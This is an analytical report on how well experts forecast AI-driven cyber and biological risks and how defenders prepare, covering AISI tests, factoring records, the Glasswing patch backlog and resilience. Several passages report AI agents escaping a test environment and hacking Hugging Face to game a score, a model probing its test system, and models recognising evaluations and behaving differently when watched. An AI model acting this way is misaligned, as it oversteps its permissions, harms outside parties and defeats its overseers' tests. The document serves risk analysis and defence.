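The participants were wrong by at least five years about an ability they considered dangerous. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. Taken at face value, the two answers mean that the risk had already risen fivefold while the experts thought they had years to prepare.

That reading probably goes too far. The survey asked people to suppose that AI passed the test in early 2026. Someone who expected this to happen in 2032 would have to imagine AI in general progressing much faster, and might raise their estimate of the risk for that reason. It is unclear how much of the increase they would attribute to the test result alone.

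AISI was similarly surprised in December 2026, though it was off by much less. After Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in April, AISI built harder simulated networks with advice from the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

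Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cybersecurity test, took five months to build, and models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours. Britain's AI minister said nobody had expected this until the following year, but that was only a month away, so the forecast may not have been far wrong. A bigger problem for AISI is that it can no longer use the test to measure how much better the next model is.

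### A forecast that was too high

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked people to predict the results of the 2025 trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with and without AI. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the answers of 77 people in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table gives the median forecast of the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

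| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Chance in a small trial can't explain the gap between the forecasts and the result in the AI group. Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate of roughly 1% to 13%, which is below even the superforecasters' forecast of 16%. The overall forecast of 12% for the other group could have been right.

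The virologists made the worst forecasts, although they knew the most about the work. They greatly overestimated how well novices would do without AI, so part of their error was about beginners rather than AI. The groups were small, and Parry and colleagues warn against using one result to draw firm conclusions about who forecasts best.

Respondents to the first survey underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test about laboratory work, while respondents to the second overestimated how much it would help a beginner in the laboratory. A defender who reacted to the first error by making every forecast earlier would have made the second error worse.

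After seeing the results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These figures may be too low, because newer models give better laboratory advice.

### The factoring record

RSA, a widely used kind of encryption, depends on the difficulty of finding which two prime numbers multiply to give a much larger number. Researchers try to factor a published series of challenge numbers to see how large a number they can manage. According to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020), they use the results to recommend key lengths. The record that year was 829 bits, while good practice called for keys of at least 2,048 bits.

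That record stood for six and a half years. Eric Lu factored a larger challenge number, of 862 bits, on 3 September 2026, as Gudipati (2026) notes in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*. Sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored one of 896 bits. PostQuantum.com reported in September that both had used AI coding agents to adapt existing open-source software to run on graphics chips, though Scientific American had initially written that Lu seemed not to have used AI.

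The jump looks less dramatic when measured by the work it took. The time that the fastest standard method needs to factor a large number N grows roughly as

exp(1.923 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, factoring an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one. Computing became much cheaper between 2020 and 2026, so a sevenfold increase is not surprising. Someone could probably have beaten the old record years earlier, but few people wanted to do the tedious programming, and AI agents made it easier. The old record showed only how far people had bothered to go, so a defender who took six years without a new one as a sign that factoring had reached its limit would have been mistaken.

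The people who set key lengths had left room for such mistakes. Breaking a 2,048-bit key takes about 35 billion times as much work as breaking an 896-bit one. Breaking an older 1,024-bit key takes only about 30 times as much, and Weis considers these keys vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of graphics chips. These ratios assume that nobody finds a better method. According to Geo News, Anthropic announced in the week of the Zero Energy result that Claude models had found a new way to attack mathematical problems used in encryption, though Anthropic saw no immediate threat.

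### Should anyone have expected the Hugging Face attack?

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI's announcement, argues that the models' ability to carry out the attack should have surprised nobody. Several independent benchmarks had shown that the best models could find unknown flaws in real software and turn them into working exploits. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over a simulated company network. In tests by the company Irregular, GPT-5.6 Sol found new flaws in widely used software and mobile devices. In many of the test results, models combined several exploits, as they did in the real attack. Epoch AI accepts that the exact details would have been hard to predict.

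This argument is convincing about capability, but the timing was harder to foresee. Epoch AI's own index shows Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol far above the earlier trend. Someone who extended that trend at the start of 2026 would have expected such an attack to become possible later than it did. The evidence that made the attack foreseeable appeared only in the months before it.

Epoch AI's argument also addresses only whether the models could attack a real company, not whether they would, though it calls their choice to do so very important. The benchmarks gave little indication of that choice, but there were some hints elsewhere. AISI had described a model that was accidentally given an impossible task and tried to get into the testing system, which set off an alert. OpenAI had seen agents get around restrictions during training. Someone who knew of both might have predicted that agents given impossible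 tasks would attack whatever kept them from a good score. It would have been much harder to predict that hundreds of them would organise and attack Hugging Face.

OpenAI needed to foresee more of this than Hugging Face did. Hugging Face only needed to know that AI agents could break into a company like itself, since the same protections work whatever the agents' reasons. OpenAI also needed to know how its agents would behave when they got stuck, because it was deciding how securely to isolate its test.

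### Familiar methods, faster

The NCSC's forecasts of how attackers would use AI have held up fairly well. In January 2024, the NCSC expected the threat up to 2025 to come from improvements to existing methods. Its May 2025 report, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, made the same forecast for the next two years and predicted more frequent and more intense attacks.

Both predictions fit what the NCSC saw in autumn 2026. On 24 November it said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers' tools worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. But the NCSC also said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The tools were also noisy, which made them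 easy to detect.

The NCSC's May 2025 forecast that fully automated advanced attacks were "unlikely" before 2027 is harder to score. The apparently fully automated intrusion that Google reported in November 2026 contradicts it only if the attack was advanced, and the conspicuous traces it left suggest that it wasn't very advanced. On the British government's scale of probability terms, "unlikely" means about 25% to 35%, so even a clear counterexample would not show that the forecast was unreasonable. In the same document, the NCSC correctly warned that "technical surprise is likely", but this gave readers nothing specific to prepare for.

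Data from the AI company Anthropic seem to support the view that little is new. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared the users' actions with a standard catalogue of attack techniques, and all 13,873 actions fit into it.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers took techniques from summaries of each account's activity and sorted them into the catalogue's existing categories. They note that the catalogue has no category for an agent that links the stages of an attack and decides what to do next, which they consider the mark of the most dangerous users. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign got the highest possible risk score, yet it used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk users. The campaign was new in how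 an agent combined those techniques.

The telecommunications company Verizon publishes a yearly report on data breaches, and the 2026 edition includes a section on how attackers use AI. According to the blogger jcmunera, the section covers 793 users of Claude, half of whom sought help with about 15 or more techniques. But Verizon produced the section with Anthropic, and the two analyses overlap, so they should not count as independent findings. Verizon (2026) says its report uses data from 2025, before the latest models.

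Familiar attacks can do much more damage when they become faster. According to jcmunera, the Verizon report found that organisations took almost eight months to fix half of their weak passwords and badly set permissions. Suppose attackers would find a particular weakness once every ten years on average. Their chance of finding it within eight months is about 6%. If AI lets them search twenty times as fast, the chance rises to 74%, even though the weakness and the method are the same. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, similarly warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, which he blamed on old weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

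A week after stating that attackers were exploiting nothing new, the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result with a post called *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The two positions are compatible because the November statement described attackers who mostly used cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access, while the December result came from two of the strongest models with their safeguards off. In Goldstein and Sastry's terms, observed use lagged behind plausibility, and a defender who looked only at reported attacks would have missed the change.

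The lag between leading closed models and open-weight ones gives defenders some warning. In July Epoch AI cited estimates that a leading open-weight model, GLM 5.2, was about as good at attacks as Anthropic models released four to seven months earlier. Epoch doubted that this gap could be used to predict when open-weight models would catch up with Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol, because those two had broken the trend.

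### What a clean record leaves open

Defenders also rely on tests in which nothing goes wrong. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share p of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Testers use the result as a 95% upper bound because a clean record would have less than a 5% chance if the true rate were any higher.

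| Runs without a bad event | 95% upper bound | Bad events at that rate in 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 8.2% | 8,200 |
| 122 | about 2.5% | about 2,500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

Even if AISI had found no misbehaviour in any of the 122 runs in its incident report, it could not have ruled out a rate of one run in 40. Only 35 of those runs used GPT-5.6 Sol, so finding no misbehaviour in them would not have ruled out a rate of 8% for that model.

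If the runs are not independent, the bound is weaker still. For example, if the 122 runs came in 12 batches, and all the runs in a batch turned out the same way because they used the same task and instructions, the testers would effectively have 12 observations, and the upper bound would be 22%.

Some models can also tell when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, as has exploiting loopholes in evaluations, and warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If a model recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well in those, only 30 of 300 clean runs are informative, and the upper bound on its rate of bad behaviour rises from 1% to almost 10%. If it recognises every test, the clean runs put no limit on what it does elsewhere. A model that believes it is in a test may also behave worse than it would in ordinary use.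 In Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 did harm while writing that everything around it was simulated.

Capability tests have a different problem when they become too easy. On Zero Energy, one generation of OpenAI's models failed every attempt and the next succeeded in every completed run. A test like this can show that a model has reached a threshold, but not how close the previous model came or how far the new one exceeds it. AISI accordingly calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling". The result is a floor for what the models can do, but not for how often an attack on a real company would succeed, because no human defenders were protecting the simulated network.

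Scores can also overstate real danger. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The novice trial that summer found no clear benefit from AI. The precaution was still reasonable, because the companies had to decide before the trial's results were available.

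### Would the tests catch a sudden jump?

Anthropic faced a similar decision in November 2026. It uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. It already treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, and it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance.

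He is more doubtful about the next model than this one. A safety margin like Goldstein and Sastry's protects a developer only if each new model improves by less than the margin. Models may improve more smoothly in biology than in computer security, but Zero Energy shows that one company's models can go from never solving a task to always solving it within a generation. Even careful tests of the earlier model would have given no warning of a jump that large.

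A developer can test a new model before releasing it, which may be early enough to keep the model from customers but is too late for defences that take 18 months to build. Pre-release testing also doesn't help if the harm happens inside the company, as when OpenAI's unreleased research model attacked Hugging Face. Nobody can safely check directly whether a model can help to create a novel weapon, so testers have to use substitute tasks and judge how much these reveal about that ability.

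### Putting a price on invented disasters

Tests and trends both start from a danger that someone has already named. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to deal with dangers that no one has named yet. One group of people imagines catastrophes in detail. A separate group of insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risks, estimates how likely each catastrophe is and what it would cost. Decision-makers combine the estimates, and the process repeats.

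The paper sorts possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined but that have not happened, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who relies only on history counts only the first group. Only after someone imagines an event does it move from the third group to the second, where it can be given a probability.

The simplest version of the mathematics comes from insurance. The total loss up to time t is

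X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far and each Z is the cost of one. On average, the yearly loss is the number of events per year times their average cost. Suppose a company has two small AI accidents a year at $1 million each. From history alone, it expects to lose $2 million a year. Its scenario writers then come up with an accident that would cost $500 million, and another that would cost $10 billion. If the underwriters give these yearly chances of 1% and 0.1%, they add $5 million and $10 million. The expected loss is now $17 million, and most of it comes from events that have never happened.

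The Hugging Face attack suggests how the method might have worked. At the start of 2026, a competent group could well have imagined an AI agent breaking out of a test and attacking an outside company to cheat. Researchers had known since the boat-racing agent of 2016 that AI systems find unintended ways to score. The group would probably not have thought of 1,200 agents sharing a message board, but the underwriters could have estimated the cost of a break-in without that detail.

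Carpenter and colleagues want the stories rich in causes and consequences, partly so that underwriters can see where someone might prevent the harm. But each added detail makes a story less likely to come true exactly as written. If a story has six details, each with a 50% chance given the ones before, the whole story has a probability of only 1.6%. An underwriter who prices that exact story will greatly underestimate the risk of the broader kind of event it illustrates. Vivid detail can also lead people to overestimate the risk, by making a story seem more believable. This is a good reason for the paper's rule that the people who invent the stories should not price them.

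The precedent that Carpenter and colleagues offer, an American terrorism insurance programme, supports only half of the proposal. The programme gives insurers invented attacks to assess. In one, a radioactive bomb goes off in Atlanta, and the programme specifies the street corner, the hour and the wind. It asks insurers what they would have to pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers, but not how likely the attack is. Insurers can work out the cost from records of buildings and policies, but they have no comparable records for the probability.

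Surveys on biological risk suggest how uncertain that probability would be. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how likely it was that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but a quarter said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more. For a loss of $1 trillion, the expected loss is $50 million at 0.005% and $10 billion at 1%, a 200-fold difference. The range narrowed after the forecasters saw the trial's results and one another's answers. They may have learned something, or only moved towards the group.

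A company could still use the exercise to compare precautions. An offline backup that would halve the cost of some disaster does so whether the yearly chance of that disaster is 0.005% or 1%, although the company needs the probability to decide whether the backup is worth buying. The total also excludes any disaster that the scenario writers failed to imagine, and Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot remove this kind of ignorance. Even a good set of scenarios about ransom and theft would probably have left out the furniture maker's overtime pay.

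## How defenders prepare for threats they cannot specify

The furniture maker could have prevented the missing overtime pay even though nobody there had listed it as a possible outcome. If someone checks the pay run on Thursday, and the office manager can restore any folder to the previous day's version, people get paid on Friday whatever went wrong. Neither measure requires the firm to predict the fault. AI developers rely more on controlling what their models will do and who can use them, which requires at least a rough idea of the danger.

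### Stronger safeguards under doubt

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the core of such a policy as a set of if-then rules. If a model reaches a certain level on a risk measure, the company must have safeguards of a certain strength, or pause until it does. The company should set that level with a safety margin, because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly.

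Suppose a company thinks a model becomes dangerous at 70 points on some test. A better harness might add 10 points to the score the company's testers got, and the model might gain another 5 before anyone tests it again. The company should then add safeguards at 55, even though some models scoring between 55 and 70 won't need them.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, though it was not sure the model needed them. Its framework called for these safeguards once a model could substantially help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out, as it had for earlier models. The safeguards included tighter security against theft of the model and filters to block help with such weapons.

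Whether to act on a doubt like this depends on the stakes as well as the odds. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, H the harm it would then do without the safeguards, r the share of that harm the safeguards prevent, and C their cost. The safeguards are worth having if

p > C / (r × H)

If, for illustration, C is $20 million, H is $10 billion and r is one half, the rule justifies acting when p exceeds 0.4%. A 5% doubt remaining after tests would be more than enough reason to act. But H is a guess, and a large enough guess would justify almost any precaution against any danger that someone has named.

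It does not help with dangers that nobody has named, and the frameworks have the same gap. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because their policies concentrate on fixed categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether a margin is wide enough.

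The companies also kept a lot of discretion. Many write that they "may consider" steps such as pausing development. Several measure their risks against those of competitors, so one company's lower standards can give another a reason to lower its own. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. A Californian law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, but a commitment only to consider a step is hard to violate.

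These scores are limited evidence about safety because they measure what companies wrote down in 2025, and a company may do more or less than its policy promises. Three of the assessors had helped write the standard they used, which borrows from industries that have learned from decades of accidents. Still, a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the field's youth explains only part of the shortfall.

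### A head start for defenders

Anthropic tried a different precaution with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model first to about 50 partners so that they could search their own software for flaws (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). Carlini and colleagues explain that Anthropic wanted defenders to start securing the most important systems before similar models became widely available. Early access guards against a capability that arrives sooner than defenders had planned for. Nobody has to predict which flaws attackers will use, because the partners look for as many as they can.

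Defenders' head start lasts until attackers can get a comparable model without restrictions, most likely an open-weight one. Epoch AI reported a lag of four to seven months for the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.2. If the same lag applies, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026.

The estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag assumes steady progress, but Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend line in Epoch AI's index of security skills. At their old pace, open-weight developers would need another seven months to make up that extra distance, so the head start would last 11 to 14 months. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the lead ran from 3 to 13 months, which widens the range to between 7 and 20. But the jump may have come from a method that other developers can easily copy, in which case the lag could stay at four to seven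 months or shrink. The estimate is too uncertain to help a defender choose between a six-month repair programme and an eighteen-month one.

Early results from the next big open-weight model fit the longer range better, though they don't rule out the shorter one. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July. On AISI's 32-step network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, closer to Opus 4.6, released in February, than to Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, it never reached the highest level, which Mythos Preview had reached on about half of the flaws. If the testers' set-ups were similar enough to compare, a leading open-weight model in late July, three and a half months into the head start, was still roughly where closed models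 had been in February. But Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and one finish in ten may be enough for an attacker with many targets.

Glasswing's head start also depended on Anthropic's competitors. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI also restricts access to its strongest security capabilities. If it had not, attackers could have used OpenAI's models instead of waiting for an open-weight one.

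Defenders can lose access to AI models too. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Any organisation that relied on one of the models for security then had to manage without it.

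### More flaws found than fixed

A head start helps defenders only if they use it to make repairs. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and publishes running totals. The table compares the November figures from Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) with the May figures preserved in a post on the Openwall security mailing list (Openwall, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
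|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those five months, maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week while Anthropic reported about 150 a week, so the backlog tripled even though the share of flaws patched doubled. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

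VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much worse figure of 217 fixes for 37,966 findings, or about 0.6%, with just 15 of the fixes coming after early September. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company, calls this "a staggering failure".

The counts are right, but the comparison is unfair. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, points out that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while maintainers have released patches for 629 flaws. The 37,966 findings are mostly unchecked candidates that Anthropic has not reported to anyone who could fix them. Neither total includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. These fixes may be most of what the Glasswing project has achieved. KIberblick adds that VulnCheck sells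 vulnerability data and ends its post with an advertisement for its products.

VulnCheck's claim about where the work piles up is better supported. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the candidates, about 17%, and confirmed 94% of those as real. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check findings. Since October, Anthropic has offered to send projects its reports without human review. This moves the checking from paid firms to the projects' maintainers, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page acknowledges that many projects already get more reports than they can handle.

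The maintainers of curl received 45 reports from Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, went through 34 of them and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. The other nine were still undecided when VulnCheck wrote about them. Few projects are checked as heavily as curl, so a larger share of the reports sent to other projects may be valid, but their maintainers have less practice at telling good reports from bad ones.

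KIberblick runs a small AI-assisted search for flaws and confirms each one before reporting it. It says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it has reported, compared with 12% for Anthropic. The two searches are hardly comparable, since KIberblick's covered 15 projects and Anthropic's covered 680, but the difference suggests that maintainers do fix flaws when the reports are few and come with proof.

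VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It could equally mean that defenders repaired the flaws before attackers could use them. Garrity's figures on duplicates are more worrying. The number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November. He thinks other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait, which would mean that attackers can find them too.

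A released patch protects the furniture maker only after someone installs it. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing and another programme into three tiers of access, which lets more defenders search for flaws. They will find more flaws that someone still has to fix.

### Keeping a model inside the company

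A developer can also decide not to release a model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. More than two dozen sources described models that had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some thought the problem could be fixed. Outsiders can't judge how bad the test results were, because the sources are anonymous and the models aren't available to examine.

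Withholding a model from the public guards against anything people might do with it, including things no tester thought to try. But the company loses sales, and defenders cannot use the model. Mills describes a compromise, favoured by some, in which companies withhold the model itself but sell narrower products built on it for science, mathematics and business.

The precaution does not prevent harm that starts inside the company. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. The Hugging Face attack supports this, since about 95% of the agents involved ran on a model OpenAI had not released. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down even if doing so hurt the company, and had already delayed training one recent model to improve security. OpenAI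 said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. After the July attack it also put stricter controls on its test systems, and some of these controls slow its research, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026).

Keeping a model secret also means fewer people can notice its flaws. GovTech's *AI Agent’s Unauthorized Hack Fuels Calls for Stronger Safeguards* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, who argues that no single firm can realistically test for every way these systems might fail. She wants independent organisations to do some of the testing. A company could give them access without releasing the model to the public, which would address part of this objection to secrecy.

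### Measures that work whatever the attack

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) observed that many approaches to AI risk work by finding harmful capabilities and changing how developers build or release AI systems. It argued that society should also get better at adapting to the AI that exists. People usually call this resilience, and in computer security it mostly means old, routine measures.

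At the furniture maker, the manager could give the agent an account that opens only the folders it is supposed to tidy. If these hold 2,000 of the drive's 40,000 files, a mishap through that account can damage at most 5% of the files. This limit holds whether the cause is a thief with the agent's password, a misread instruction or an agent that does more than she asked. The drawback is that she has to widen the access whenever the job grows.

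A nightly backup limits the loss to one day's work, provided that an intruder who reaches the main drive can't also reach the backup. Defenders should also practise restoring the backup, so that they know before an attack how long it takes. Copying back 4 terabytes at 100 megabytes a second, for example, takes about 11 hours. A rehearsal might also reveal that only one person knows the backup password, which would delay recovery if that person were away.

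Several such barriers together can be much stronger than any one of them. If an attack gets past each of three barriers 20% of the time, independently, it gets past all three only 0.8% of the time. But if the same administrator password opens all three, an intruder who has it can bypass them all, so the firm's real protection may be close to that of a single barrier.

Fast repair is the least general of these measures because it works only on flaws that someone has found. It is still useful against many attacks because, as the NCSC found, attackers who use AI have mostly exploited old weaknesses. The Hugging Face attack was an exception. According to Epoch AI, it involved at least three previously unknown flaws across OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, so neither company had patches to install.

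### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face therefore had to rely on noticing the intruders and limiting what they could do. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses language models to separate real warning signs from routine activity in its security records, and a combination of several signs revealed the break-in. By then the agents had spent a weekend moving through several internal computer clusters. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that serious alerts reach a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the alert for this attack took longer.

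The investigators used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents worked out what happened in what order, listed the login details the intruders had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours rather than the usual days.

Hugging Face's investigators first tried leading commercial models, but the analysis meant submitting large amounts of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. So the company ran GLM 5.2 on its own computers, which also avoided sending the stolen login details to an outside provider. It advises other defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it.

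Safeguards against misuse had therefore hindered a victim, a drawback that few people would have thought to include in C. An open-weight model had helped the victim instead, although the spread of such models ends the head start of a programme like Glasswing. Hugging Face does not conclude that providers should drop their filters. Providers could approve security teams in advance, though a small firm under attack for the first time would probably not be on the list.

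Hugging Face closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed login details without knowing which model had attacked it. It still didn't know when it published its account on 16 July, five days before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI later said that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity and begun containing the damage when the two companies got in touch. The response came too late to stop the agents from reading internal data and copying private code, which no backup can undo. But Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download, through which the harm could have spread much further.

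### Is resilience neglected?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for a broad portfolio of defences, of which making models behave well is only one part. They call resilience the most neglected part today and want it to become central, mainly because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, restricting release and holding models back can only give defenders more time, and the outcome depends on how they use it.

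*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, presents resilience as an alternative to restrictions on what companies may release, and discusses why governments have been reluctant to invest in it. One likely difficulty is that a backup nobody needed looks like wasted money, whereas a government that blocks a dangerous model can point to what it did. The essay claims that resilience has been neglected but gives no figures. It also announces a research organisation that will work on resilience, among other things, so the claim is not disinterested. The repair backlog is some evidence for it. AI has made flaws far easier to find, while the number of people who check and repair them has not grown nearly as fast.

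Resilience can replace the other precautions only to the extent that people can reverse the harm. After a cyberattack, a company can restore files, replace passwords and pay wages a few days late. Stelling and colleagues cite AI-enabled biological weapons as a case where the harm could be irreversible, leaving little chance to learn from a first mistake. Hospitals and vaccines could limit an epidemic, but they could not undo the deaths that occurred before anyone noticed it. For such dangers, safeguards are worth applying when safety is in doubt, even if most of the doubts turn out to be unfounded.

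## Which side uncertainty hurts more

Unpredictable AI means that defenders must prepare for attacks they can't foresee, while attackers must rely on tools they can't fully trust. Researchers have long disagreed about which side AI will favour. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) left the long-run balance unresolved. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collected nine arguments for each side and found that computer security has too many aspects for a single answer.

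One argument is that unreliable tools deter attackers. An attack usually has to get past several defences, and a mistake at any of them can expose it. The attacker may then face arrest or, if it is a state, sanctions or bombing. Lohn suggests that attackers could be reluctant to use AI agents because AI has difficulty judging how people will react to its actions. If agents made fewer errors, that reluctance might disappear.

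The opposing argument is that failure does attackers very little harm. According to *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), attackers can rerun a failed attack, so they can use tools still in early development. Defenders who use AI to spot intruders are hurt both by false alarms, which disrupt normal work, and by missed intruders, since a single one can defeat the whole defence. They also have to test patches before installing them, which takes hospital systems an average of 471 days. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the lack of standard quality checks for AI tools holds back defenders in critical sectors, but not attackers.

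These arguments are compatible because an attacker needs only one successful campaign, but that campaign has to get past every defence in its way. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that attackers may need only one flaw, but that most attacks take several actions, any of which defenders can detect.

### Who has the advantage now?

In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, a working draft from July, Rescorla (2026) judges that the situation "favors attackers and may continue to do so for some time". Attackers have similar tools to defenders, so they are likely to find the same flaws and use them before repairs reach users. Rescorla cites a more hopeful argument from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, that flaws are finite and defenders can eventually remove them all. Rescorla accepts that this may happen, but points out that Mozilla, unlike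 most defenders, had early access to Mythos, which found 271 flaws in Firefox.

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* also predicts that attackers will gain more in the short term, but partly for nearly the opposite reason. AI searches are partly random, so the two sides may find different flaws, and defenders may spend their time repairing ones attackers would never have found. In Lohn's example, a defender blocks a million methods of attack and a weaker attacker knows only a thousand. If the million are 99.9% of all possible methods and the attacker's thousand are a random selection, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%, compared with zero if the defender finds everything the attacker does.

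A head start and fast repairs help a great deal if both sides find the same flaws, but much less if they find different ones. The rise in duplicate reports in Anthropic's ledger suggests considerable overlap, which supports Rescorla's account and makes a head start more valuable.

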